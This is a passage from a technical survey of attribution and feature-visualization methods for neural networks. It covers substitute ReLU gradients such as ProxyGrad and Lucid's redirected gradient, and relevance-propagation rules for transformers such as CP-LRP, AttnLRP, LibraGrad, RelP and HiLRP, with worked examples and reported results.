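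One version of the game gives the gradient, and another gives the alpha-beta rule for any α and β, which deep Taylor decomposition had not explained. The results are exact for ReLU networks. As the paper acknowledges, other games might describe the same network equally well, so the equivalence does not show that the alpha-beta rule is the right way to explain the network.

The paper also repeats the cascading randomization test, but compares the distributions of paths instead of the maps. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no path in common. The distance rose sharply when the last layer was randomized, and stayed close to the level for completely random networks. Yet some maps kept much of their structure. On VGG-16, the maps from the basic rule with ε had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the originals even after the entire network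 was randomized.

The paths thus contain information about the last layers, but adding them up to score each pixel removes that information. As the paper says, this shows where the method fails but doesn't fix it. The jump in distance is also less impressive than it sounds, because every path begins at the output layer and changing that layer's weights will almost always change the distribution.

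The game does lead to new rules. Making the players favor the strongest routes gives sharper maps, and this and other settings were tuned on a small set of images. On VGG-16, the tuned rule placed 68.5% of its relevance inside the outlines of the labeled objects, compared with 61.3% for the basic rule with ε. On ResNet-50, it was only slightly ahead of the gamma rule, at 71.9% to 71.1%. The older LRP rules remained better at identifying pixels whose removal lowers the class score. Placing relevance on the labeled object also doesn't show that a rule is sensitive to the class, since the z-plus maps for Arras and colleagues' question-answering task also highlighted the right objects.

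## Substitute ReLU gradients for optimizing an input

Some researchers try to learn what a unit detects by using backward passes to search for an input that activates it as strongly as possible. Closed ReLUs are a more serious obstacle here than in attribution, because a unit that is off has a zero gradient and the search can't start. PatternNet and the relevance rules above would not help, since they send nothing through closed ReLUs either. The redirected ReLU gradient and ProxyGrad do send a signal through, by changing the gate only in the backward pass.

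### Searching from a silent unit

Researchers call this search activation maximization or feature visualization. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, it resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Each step computes the gradient of the unit's activation f with respect to the input x and moves the input a little way along it:

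x ← x + μ · ∇f(x),

where μ is the step size. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, started from random noise and took 2,560 steps for most of their images.

Random noise may contain nothing that the unit responds to. Network B has this problem at (1, 1), where its gradient is (0, 0) and the input never changes. If the backward pass ignores the gate, the gradient becomes (1, 1). With a step size of 0.1, each step then raises i1 + i2 by 0.2, and after six steps the sum is 3.2 and the unit is on. From there the true gradient is also (1, 1), so the search can continue with unmodified backpropagation.

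Often a simpler remedy is to maximize the value entering the unit's ReLU instead of the value leaving it. In Network B, the value entering the ReLU is i1 + i2 − 3, whose gradient is (1, 1) everywhere. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024) does this by inserting layers that copy the value just before the ReLU. totti0223's *Lucid for Keras (lucid4keras)* makes the target layer's ReLU linear, which has the same effect.

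This removes only the ReLU at the target, so it fails if the inactive ReLUs are in earlier layers. Longon left out the first residual block of ResNet18 because its input comes from a max-pooling layer, where the gradients were often zero. If every ReLU that feeds a pooling window is inactive, no gradient passes back through that window.

### The redirected gradient in Lucid

Lucid is the software library that Olah and colleagues developed from their code for *Feature Visualization*. It includes a substitute gradient for ReLUs, and visual, a library for PyTorch, contains a documented port. Let z be the value entering a ReLU and R the backward signal, which is positive if raising the ReLU's output would help the search. (The code works with a loss to be minimized, so its signs are reversed.) For each image and each ReLU layer, the port does the following:

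1. It applies the normal gates, which set R to zero wherever z is negative.
2. If any signal in the layer is still nonzero, it passes these signals on, exactly as the ordinary gradient would.
3. If they are all zero, it returns to the original signals and removes only the negative ones at units where z is negative.

A negative signal at a unit that is off would push z further below zero and leave the unit off. In the third step, the units that are on have no signal, so only positive signals pass, as with deconvnet's gate. Deconvnet uses this gate in every layer, but the redirected gradient uses it only in a layer that would otherwise block every signal.

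When the goal is to excite a single unit, no other unit in its layer has a signal, so the override takes effect if that unit is off. In the layers below, the signal spreads over many units. Some of them are usually on, so the normal gates apply and the silent ones still receive no signal. The override therefore changes little, and mostly at the target unit.

The port also covers ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6, which is therefore flat both below 0 and above 6. If the whole layer is blocked, a unit whose input is above 6 passes only signals that would lower that input.

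The port uses the override only for the first 16 steps, less than 1% of a 2,560-step run, and then switches to the true gradient. This is probably because the search needs the override only to leave the flat region. Once the target is active, the true gradient shows which changes raise its activation, and almost all of the image develops under that gradient.

A fixed limit can also be too short. With a step size of 0.03 in Network B, each step raises the sum by 0.06, so the sum has reached only 2.96 after 16 steps. The override then ends with the unit still off, and the search stops permanently.

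### A direction to move is not a contribution

The table shows the values that several backward rules assign to each input at (1, 1) when the aim is to raise y. The last row splits the output's actual change from the reference equally between the two inputs.

| Rule at the ReLU | Network A, per input | Network B, per input |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected gradient | 0 | 1 |
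| Gate ignored | 1 | 1 |
| ProxyGrad with slope s | s | s |
| Share of the output's change | 0.5 | 0 |

In Network B, ignoring the gate gives the same scores as deconvnet. They give a useful direction for changing the input, but they don't measure each input's contribution to the output. In Network A, ignoring the gate also gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2, although the output changed by 1. These scores don't give a useful direction either, because y is already at its maximum.

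The redirected gradient handles both raising and lowering y correctly in Network A. When the aim is to raise y, it blocks the signal because the hidden unit lowers y and is already off. When the aim is to lower y, the signal changes sign, passes through and gives each input −1, which is correct because lowering both inputs reduces y. The rule therefore works for optimizing an input but not for attribution. A contribution to −y should be the contribution to y with its sign reversed, yet the rule gives (0, 0) for y and (−1, −1) for −y.

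One can also check an optimized input more directly than an attribution, by running it through the unmodified network and measuring the unit's activation. A poor backward rule therefore wastes optimization steps but cannot inflate the measured activation.

### ProxyGrad

Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, go further and change every ReLU for the whole search. A leaky ReLU outputs z when z is positive and s · z when z is negative, where s is a small positive slope. Their method, ProxyGrad, keeps the ordinary ReLU in the forward pass and uses the leaky slope in the backward pass:

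signal passed down = R if z ≥ 0, and s · R if z < 0.

The original network's forward pass determines which units count as on. Using leaky ReLUs in both passes would also keep the gradient signal from vanishing, but it would change the activations and therefore the network's predictions.

Linse and colleagues wanted to fix uneven gradients as well as zero gradients. They use toy problems in which each pixel lies between −1 (black) and 1 (white), and a completely white image is best. If the function to maximize is the sum of ReLU(x) over all pixels, pixels that start below zero never change because their gradient is zero. With a leaky ReLU, whose slope is s for negative inputs, these pixels do change, but at s times the speed of the others. The researchers call this difference in speed the race of patterns, and they expect it to slow the search considerably in a network with many layers.

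There can also be local maxima, where every small change makes things worse although a better input exists elsewhere. One of their examples, for a single pixel, is

f(x) = L(x) + L(−0.2x),

where L is a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1. A white pixel gives 0.98 and a black one only 0.1. But for negative x, the slope of f is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so gradient ascent makes a dark pixel darker and ends at black. With a backward slope of 0.3, the computed slope becomes 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the pixel moves toward white. Starting from x = −0.5, f first falls from 0.05 to 0 and then rises to 0.98. ProxyGrad can thus move against the true gradient even where that gradient is not zero.

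The substitute gradient can also have the wrong sign. Take y = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5), which is highest at x = 0.5. At x = 0.2, the first ReLU is on and the second is off, so the true slope is 1 and the search should move right. ProxyGrad computes 1 − 2s instead. If s is more than 0.5, this is negative and the search moves away from the maximum, because the backward pass gives too much weight to an inactive unit that would lower the output if it were on. At s = 1, the backward pass treats the network as linear.

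*Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (2025) describes a related method with the same two extremes. The method softens the gates in the backward pass by an amount that depends on a temperature. According to the online demonstration, *Excitation Pullbacks*, a very low temperature gives roughly the ordinary, noisy gradient, and a very high one makes the model linear.

### Results on ResNet18

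Linse and colleagues tested ProxyGrad on a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They started from a gray image with random noise and changed it step by step to maximize the score of a class. In some runs they also blurred and rotated the image slightly after each step, a common form of regularization that discourages fragile patterns. They scaled every step to the same length, so any advantage had to come from the direction of the steps. The table gives approximate average scores in the original ReLU network, with ProxyGrad at favorable slopes.

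| Steps | Blur and rotation | Ordinary gradient | ProxyGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | yes | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | no | 300 | 330 |
| 500 | yes | 100 | 130 |

ProxyGrad was better in all four comparisons. Replacing the ReLUs with leaky ones in both passes tended to produce images that scored lower than those made with the ordinary gradient. So the improvement seems to depend on the mismatch between the two passes, at least when the network was trained with ordinary ReLUs.

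The experiment supports the broader claim that a leaky backward pass finds better directions, but it provides little evidence about silent units. The ordinary gradient reached a score of 30 or 40 within ten steps, so the search started without difficulty. A class score in ResNet18 does not pass through a final ReLU, and the signal can reach the image along many paths.

A higher score also does not guarantee a more informative image. Olah and colleagues warn that an unconstrained search tends to produce noise and fine repetitive patterns that strongly activate a unit but do not occur in real images. Linse and colleagues found ProxyGrad's images clearer and less noisy after 2,500 steps at a slope of 0.075, but they judged this by eye.

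Very high slopes lowered the scores again. At a slope of 0.3, the image for the class "poncho" resembled an animal's face, as did images for other classes unrelated to animals. Linse and colleagues suspect that a large part of the network processes faces and dominates the backward signal. They recommend trying several slopes, since the best one may depend on the regularization and other settings.

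### Training with a substitute slope

The same backward rule can train a network's weights. Linse and colleagues trained ResNet18 from scratch on pictures of everyday objects and animals (Caltech101), birds (CUB) and flowers, with five runs per setting. The table shows average test accuracy in percent. For methods that have a slope, it shows the result for the best of three slopes.

| Dataset | ReLU | Leaky ReLU in both passes | ProxyGrad |
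|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 56.0 | 62.2 | 62.9 |
| CUB | 58.8 | 61.2 | 58.9 |
| Flowers | 74.0 | 76.1 | 75.3 |

ProxyGrad clearly beat the plain ReLU on Caltech101, but its lead over the leaky ReLU was smaller than the variation between runs. It gained almost nothing on birds. In a second architecture with fixed edge filters, the best versions of the three methods were within one percentage point of each other on every dataset.

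*The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) uses a substitute gradient to revive units that have stopped responding to any training example. It keeps the ReLU in the forward pass and takes the backward slope from a smooth function. On CIFAR-100, VGG-16 reached 64.5% accuracy this way, compared with 48.7% with the same smooth function in both passes. A leaky backward slope did not produce a similar benefit.

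### Limits in practice

The port in visual can miss many of a network's ReLUs. PyTorch lets a programmer add a ReLU as a layer object or as a function call, and the port replaces only the objects, as documented. It also searches only the top level of a model, so it misses ReLUs nested inside blocks, as most of them are in ResNet18. A ReLU the port misses keeps its ordinary gradient, and the only symptom may be an image that never changes. The software index ecosyste.ms lists Lucid's repository as archived, with the last change in February 2023. ProxyGrad has a short PyTorch implementation, but the user has to replace every activation in the model with it.

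Neither method has a direct counterpart in networks without hard gates. The redirected gradient acts only when every signal in a layer is exactly zero, which practically never happens with smooth activations such as GELU or SiLU. Linse and colleagues tested only ReLUs and leaky ReLUs in convolutional networks.

Gradient ascent can still move z in the wrong direction when the activation is smooth. At z = −3, SiLU outputs about −0.14 and has a slope of about −0.09, so maximizing the output lowers z further, and the output rises toward zero but never becomes positive. A positive substitute slope would make ascent raise z, but so would maximizing z itself, which needs no change to the backward pass. Feature visualization does work on networks with smooth activations, and *VITAL* (2025) applies it to ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with GELU activations, and to vision transformers.

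## Relevance propagation rules for transformers

Bach and colleagues designed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers, which consist mostly of weighted sums and ReLUs. Other researchers later applied it to transformers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), for example, used it to measure the relevance of individual attention heads, stopping the backward pass before it reached the input. But transformers also multiply signals together and divide them by one another, and in those layers the original rules create or destroy relevance. Opening the gates of closed ReLUs would not fix this, because they do not cause it. Most of the replacement rules treat part of a layer as a constant during the backward pass.

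### Why the scores stop adding up

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic LRP rule equals gradient times input, and its scores add up to the output. This follows from how the layers respond to scaling. If multiplying all of a layer's inputs by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^k, then by a theorem of Euler's

Σ xi · ∂f/∂xi = k · f(x).

Weighted sums and ReLUs have k = 1, so gradient times input preserves the total. Other transformer layers have a different k or none at all:

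| Layer | Output when all inputs double | Total of gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum or ReLU, no bias | doubles | the output |
| Product of two signals | quadruples | twice the output |
| Normalization | stays the same | zero |
| Softmax, GELU or SiLU | follows no fixed pattern | varies |

Attention contains both products and a softmax. For each word, an attention head computes a weighted average of values, one from each word in the text. To get the weights, it multiplies a query from the current word by a key from each word, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, if two words have scores of 0 and 1.1 and values of 0 and 4, their weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and the output is 0.25 · 0 + 0.75 · 4 = 3.

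This output of 3 comes entirely from multiplying the weight, 0.75, by the value, 4. The derivative is 0.75 with respect to the value and 4 with respect to the weight, so gradient times input assigns a relevance of 3 to each. The total is 6, twice the output. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove in *LibraGrad* that this doubling happens whenever a network multiplies two parts that would each conserve relevance by themselves.

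Further back, the softmax reduces the attention weight's relevance from 3 to 0.82, and the product of query and key doubles that to 1.65. The values, keys and queries together receive 4.65, an excess of 1.65. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) show that for attention in general, this excess is twice the covariance between the scores and the values' effects on the output. They expect the covariance to be nonzero in practice because both depend on the same words.

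Layer normalization has the opposite effect. It subtracts the mean from a vector of activations and divides the result by the standard deviation. Multiplying the activations by a positive number does not change the output, so the output is flat in that direction even though it responds to other changes. Dividing a vector by its length, a simpler operation with the same property, turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). For the first output, 0.6, gradient times input assigns the two inputs relevances of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero. Real normalization layers add a small constant ε to the variance, so a little relevance remains. Ali and colleagues calculate this fraction as ε / (ε + variance), which is about one millionth for a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶.

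With smooth activations, gradient times input can have the opposite sign from the activation's output. At z = −3, SiLU outputs −0.14, but its slope is also negative, so gradient times input is +0.26.

### Holding weights and statistics constant

Ali and colleagues' conservative propagation (CP-LRP) treats the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization as constants. Each layer then becomes a weighted sum, for which the basic rule works. In the two-word example, the second word's value gets a relevance of 3 and everything else gets 0. In the normalization example, the first input gets 0.6 and the second gets 0. A programmer only has to exclude the constant quantities from differentiation and then compute gradient times input, so the method takes no more computation than an ordinary gradient.

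They tested it on nine datasets, including film reviews, tweets and molecules. They started from an empty input, added words or parts of a graph from the highest score to the lowest, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. The table shows results for three of the datasets, and a larger area is better.

| Method | SST-2 (short film reviews) | IMDB (long film reviews) | BACE (molecules) |
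|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.646 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.645 |
| Normalization constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.702 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.707 |

Using both rules worked best on all nine datasets, but the normalization rule brought most of the improvement. The attention rule alone made the scores slightly worse on two of the three datasets shown.

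Better conservation sometimes improved the ranking only slightly. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the total attribution from gradient times input was almost anticorrelated with the network's output, while CP-LRP's total followed the output closely. Yet gradient times input scored 0.942 on the feature-addition test, and CP-LRP scored 0.948.

Gradient times input extrapolates to an activation of zero, and normalization is flat in that direction, so the attributions sum to roughly zero. This matters less for activation patching, which replaces one realistic activation with another, a change that usually points in a different direction. The difference may explain why removing normalization from GPT-2 hardly improved gradient estimates of patching in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, even though normalization is important for gradient times input.

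Holding quantities constant is still common. According to *Playing the Network Backward*, the 2026 vision transformer method DAVE also holds the attention weights and normalization statistics constant.

### Sending relevance through the softmax

CP-LRP cannot explain why a model attended to one word and not another. In the two-word example, the query and keys determine that the second word gets three quarters of the attention, but CP-LRP assigns them no relevance. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore propagates relevance through the attention weights too.

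Their rule for a product gives each factor an equal share, which is also the Shapley value if both factors start from zero. The second word's value and its attention weight then get 1.5 each instead of 3 each, which removes the double counting. For the softmax, they use

relevance of score i = zi · (Ri − si · Σ Rj),

where zi is the score, si is the resulting weight and Ri is the relevance that this weight received. The second word's score gets 1.1 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 1.5) = 0.41, which the query and the key share equally.

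| Method | Values | Queries and keys | Total (output: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 1.65 | 4.65 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1.91 |

AttnLRP loses 1.09 units of relevance in the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by comparing it to a bias. If all N scores are zero, the softmax still gives every word a weight of 1/N, and that weight cannot be attributed to any score.

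Earlier adaptations of LRP forced the softmax to conserve relevance, for example by passing each weight's relevance straight to its score. This can fail badly when a score is 0. The first word in the example has a score of 0 but a weight of 0.25. If that score receives any relevance, the next step has to divide by 0 to share it between query and key. Achtibat and colleagues show the effect on a question about a passage on Mount Everest. Two of the older rules produced relevance values as large as 10¹⁵ and maps that looked like random noise, while the values from CP-LRP and AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4.

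The softmax rule in AttnLRP is the same as gradient times input for that layer, so it has the same problem in flat regions. If one word receives all the attention, its softmax output s_i is 1 and the rule passes no relevance back through the softmax. Temperature-adjusted gradients address this case directly.

AttnLRP treats normalization as CP-LRP does, and it passes relevance through activation functions unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers had no special rule for these functions. Passing relevance through unchanged amounts to replacing the slope f′(z) with f(z)/z. For a ReLU, this ratio is the ordinary gate, so a closed ReLU still blocks the signal. For SiLU, it is σ(z), the same as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a reference value of 0. At z = −1.28, where the true slope is zero,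 the rule uses 0.22 and a signal gets through. But at z = −5 it uses 0.007, which is smaller than the true slope's magnitude. The rule therefore corrects the total relevance but does not reliably carry signals through flat regions.

### Tests of AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues replaced parts of the input, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. They used the vision transformer ViT-B-16 on photographs and the language model LLaMa 2 (7 billion parameters) on film reviews and Wikipedia text. For two other models, they measured how often the highest-scoring word lay in the correct answer to a question about a passage. Higher is better in every column.

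| Method | ViT, photographs | LLaMa 2, reviews | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

On ViT, the attention rules account for little of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP. For this model, AttnLRP also used the gamma rule, which favors positive contributions and reduces noise. Adding the gamma rule to CP-LRP raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, close to AttnLRP's 6.19.

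Similarly, the large difference on Mixtral may come from something other than attention. Mixtral divides its work among several subnetworks called experts and uses another softmax to choose between them. It also multiplies signals inside each expert. Flan-T5 has no experts, and the two methods performed almost equally on it. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the difference to Mixtral's additional nonlinear layers.

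AttnLRP also assigns relevance to a model's internal neurons. When the small language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", the method identified a relevant neuron that responds to texts about cold. The researchers then switched that neuron off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, and the model wrote that ice bears live in a candy store. Amplifying the sweets neuron might have had this effect even if the cold neuron had been irrelevant, so the experiment is weak evidence for the attribution.

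### LibraGrad and gated products

Many newer transformers contain a gated product, which multiplies one signal by the activation of another. Gradient times input counts such products twice, as it does in attention. LibraGrad corrects this double counting by halving the gradient of each branch. It also treats the attention weights, the normalization denominator and the gate σ(z) inside SiLU as constants.

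With these rules, FullGrad's scores for inputs and biases again add up to the output, as they do in ReLU networks. Mehri and colleagues tested this on seven large vision models with 100 photographs, and the average gap between FullGrad's total and the output fell from 11.0 to 0.0. The gap was 13.6 for AttnLRP and 216 for CP-LRP, but these two methods let biases absorb relevance, so the comparison favors FullGrad.

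A separate test covered up image patches from the highest-ranked to the lowest and scored how much the models' accuracy fell. On average across the same seven models and 1,000 photographs, the rules raised the score of gradient times input from 30.7 to 45.1, and that of FullGrad+, which also adds up the scores from every layer, from 40.6 to 64.2. AttnLRP scored 44.9, integrated gradients 32.1 and a random ranking 25.4. The new rules also helped in MLP-Mixer, an image classifier without attention, so attention is not the only source of the problem.

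Mehri and colleagues then removed individual rules from FullGrad+ on one model, EVA2-S:

| Rules in use | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 71.7 |
| All except activation functions | 71.6 |
| All except gated products | 67.0 |
| All except attention | 65.2 |
| All except attention and normalization | 61.2 |
| All except normalization | 49.9 |
| None | 48.0 |

Normalization again matters most. The rule for smooth activations makes almost no difference, which Mehri and colleagues attribute to these functions often being saturated. SiLU's slope and σ(z) are both close to 1 for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z, so the rule has little to correct. The rules also interact. Removing only the normalization rule did more damage than removing both it and the attention rule, so testing one rule in isolation can mislead.

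### Relevance patching in language models

Zhang and Wang found large errors in attribution patching, the gradient-based approximation to activation patching, but did not test a backward pass with modified rules throughout the network. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tests such a pass. Its method, relevance patching, replaces the gradient in attribution patching with the backward signal from LRP. It holds attention weights, normalization statistics and the gates in GELU and SiLU constant, and halves the signal at gated products. Like attribution patching, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

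They tested it on indirect object identification, in which a model reads a prompt such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" and must supply "Anna". For each of 100 prompts, they made a second version with the two names swapped. They then replaced activations in one version with those from the other and recorded the change in the model's preference for the right name. They correlated these measured effects with the estimates from both fast methods.

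The eight models were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Pythia, two of Qwen2, and Gemma2-2B, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Relevance patching generally correlated better with the measured effects, especially for the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) and for the layers between attention layers. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation for these in-between layers rose from 0.006 to 0.956.

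This is the best evidence that modified backward rules can help in language models, because the researchers could measure the true effect of each replacement. But a correlation does not depend on overall scale, so estimates that are all ten times too small could still correlate perfectly with the true effects. The relevance patching comparison also covers only names, a favorable task on which Zhang and Wang's curvature correction also worked much better than it did on facts. Because the comparison switches on several rules at once, it does not show which of them is responsible.

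Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also searched Pythia-70M for the circuit that makes a verb agree with its subject. Relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients and used less computation.

### Relevance for word positions

Transformers also encode the order of the words. Some add a position vector to each word's vector, while others rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier LRP methods for transformers violate conservation and lose information about structure because they ignore these positional encodings.

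Suppose a word's vector contributes 2 to an output and the vector for its position contributes 1. If the attribution ends at the sum of the two vectors, the word gets all 3, including credit that belongs to its position. If it counts only the word's own vector, 1 is missing from the total. Ali and colleagues used the combined vectors when they checked conservation, so their test could not detect this problem. CP-LRP has more difficulty with rotated queries and keys because it gives queries and keys no relevance.

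### Comparison with removing one word at a time

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) compares CP-LRP and AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores. A leave-one-out score is the change in output when one feature is removed, so it satisfies implementation invariance. The paper shows that AttnLRP violates this property.

Their example is the product x1 · x2 · x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each multiplication in half:

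| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, computed as (x1 · x2) · x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, computed as x1 · (x2 · x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The factor that enters at the last multiplication gets twice as much relevance as each of the other two. If the software treated the product of all three as one operation, AttnLRP's rule would give each factor 8. Removing any one factor lowers the output by 24. Gradient times input matches these leave-one-out effects because it assigns 24 to each factor, for a total of three times the output. No method can both match the size of these effects and conserve the total.

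The same ambiguity arises in linear attention, which omits the softmax, so a programmer can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first and get the same result. You and colleagues built both versions with identical weights to classify small images of digits. The two AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79, although the networks compute the same function. Their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both versions, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance alone does not guarantee agreement. Standard attention has a softmax between the two products, which rules out this particular regrouping.

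The second experiment used BERT, a 12-layer language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. You et al. hid one word at a time to get the leave-one-out scores. They also calculated a perturbation gap, which is how much higher the output stays when the lowest-ranked words are removed first than when the highest-ranked are. A larger gap indicates a better ranking.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
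|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, a set of short reviews, bypassing the softmax raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.52. Most of the improvement came from the later layers. Bypassing the softmax only in the last six layers gave 0.55, compared with 0.29 for only the first six. On IMDB, whose reviews are much longer, the correlation hardly changed.

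You et al. suggest two reasons why the softmax rule does harm. If all scores are equal, the softmax spreads attention evenly by default, and AttnLRP distributes relevance as if the words had caused this. If the scores are large but similar, removing one word can change the attention a lot, but the slope at the current scores does not reflect this. Comparing AttnLRP with CP-LRP does not fully separate these effects from that of the product rule, because CP-LRP also sends all relevance to the values instead of half.

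It is also unclear how far leave-one-out should serve as the standard. In Network A, it assigns zero to both inputs because either can replace the other. Long reviews probably contain many such interchangeable words, which would explain why leave-one-out had less than half the perturbation gap of either LRP method on IMDB. On SST, AttnLRP had a slightly larger gap than CP-LRP even though it agreed much less with leave-one-out. The results therefore favor CP-LRP for predicting the effect of removing a single word, but not for ranking words in general.

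CP-LRP misses such effects in a different way. In the two-word example, hiding the first word would shift all attention to the second and raise the output from 3 to 4, so the first word's leave-one-out score is −1. CP-LRP gives it 0 because it treats the weights as fixed at 0.25 and 0.75.

### HiLRP and the cost of a missing rule

When a layer has no specific rule, the software uses the ordinary derivative. This preserves total relevance for weighted sums and ReLUs but usually not for other layers, so each new kind of layer needs a new rule. Requiring conservation excludes some rules but can leave more than one, as the different rules for products show.

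Hierarchical vision transformers show how quickly this becomes a burden. They process an image at several resolutions, and each design has its own way of restricting attention or merging neighboring patches. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, reduce these designs to four types of operation:

| Operation | Example | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | merging four neighboring patches | gamma rule |
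| Product of two signals | attention weights times values | hold one factor constant |
| Normalization or gate | layer normalization | hold the denominator or gate constant |
| Rearrangement | dividing an image into windows | move the relevance with the signal |

If every operation preserves the total relevance, so does any combination of them. To apply the rules to a new model built from these operations, a programmer only has to assign each module to one of the four types.

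The researchers compared holding attention weights constant with AttnLRP's softmax rule, and chose to hold them constant. Constant weights retained 82% of the relevance, while the softmax rule retained 29%. However, the softmax rule located objects better on the standard vision transformer ViT-B.

They then applied AttnLRP to five hierarchical models without adding rules for the new layers. The table compares AttnLRP with HiLRP on 100 images per model. "Hits" is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lay on the labeled object. "Total" is the sum of the scores divided by the output, which should be 1.

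| Model | AttnLRP, hits | AttnLRP, total | HiLRP, hits | HiLRP, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

AttnLRP's totals were either zero or more than three times too large, yet its maps mostly pointed to the right object. A map whose positive and negative scores cancel still has a highest point, so someone who checked only the maps would miss the error. The test is also easy, because the objects in these photographs tend to be large and central.

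Relevance can sum to zero because of how the rules are implemented in software. A programmer changes the rule for a layer by replacing the code for that type of layer. But timm, a popular library of vision models, has variants of the normalization layer that run their own code and so bypass the replacement. If a single normalization layer keeps its ordinary derivative, the relevance of each patch adds up to exactly zero, without any error message. HiLRP therefore replaces the code for each variant separately, checks every normalization layer as the model runs, and aborts if one runs with its original code.

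HiLRP's own totals are far from 1. Nishankar and colleagues prove that the individual operations conserve relevance apart from biases and small stabilizing constants, but the gamma rule in the first layers, which turn pixels into patches, causes further deviations. On EfficientViT-B2, the total also depends heavily on the gamma rule's setting, which the theory does not determine. A comparison with Shapley values estimated for segments of 50 images provides better evidence. On this model, HiLRP's rank correlation with the Shapley values was 0.42, compared with 0.28 for integrated gradients and 0.08 for Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's activations by their gradients. The comparison did not include AttnLRP, so it does not show how much the corrected totals improve the ranking.

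Some models still fall outside the four types. MobileViT-v2 normalizes over the whole image, so every position depends on every other. The researchers tried holding the image-wide mean constant, by analogy with layer normalization, but this made the maps worse without improving the total. State-space models, which pass information along a sequence through a recurrence instead of attention, would need a fifth rule.

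*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) also works below the level of layers. Its method follows the graph of elementary operations that software already builds to compute gradients, and distributes relevance at each operation. Using smaller units reduces the number of rules but makes the result depend more on how a programmer arranged the calculation, as with x1 · x2 · x3. You et al. suggest instead treating a larger part of the attention layer as one unit. That would make the scores less arbitrary, but every new design of attention would again need its own rule.

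## Gradient Interaction Modifications for attention

Attention can create flat regions in a language model without ReLU. If two words carry the same information and share nearly all of a head's attention, lowering one word's score only shifts attention to the other, and the output hardly changes. The gradient for each score is then close to zero, although the model depends on the two words together. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair. Its method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), tries to correct for it in the backward pass and clearly beats the plain gradient in the paper's tests. But the method's new softmax rule seems to contribute much less than the two rules it shares with AttnLRP.

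### Why the gradient vanishes

An attention head turns scores a1, ..., aN into weights sj = exp(aj) / Σ exp(ak). Let gk be the slope of the model's output z with respect to the weight sk, which measures how much z would gain from more attention to word k. The weights always add up to 1, so raising aj raises sj and lowers all the others:

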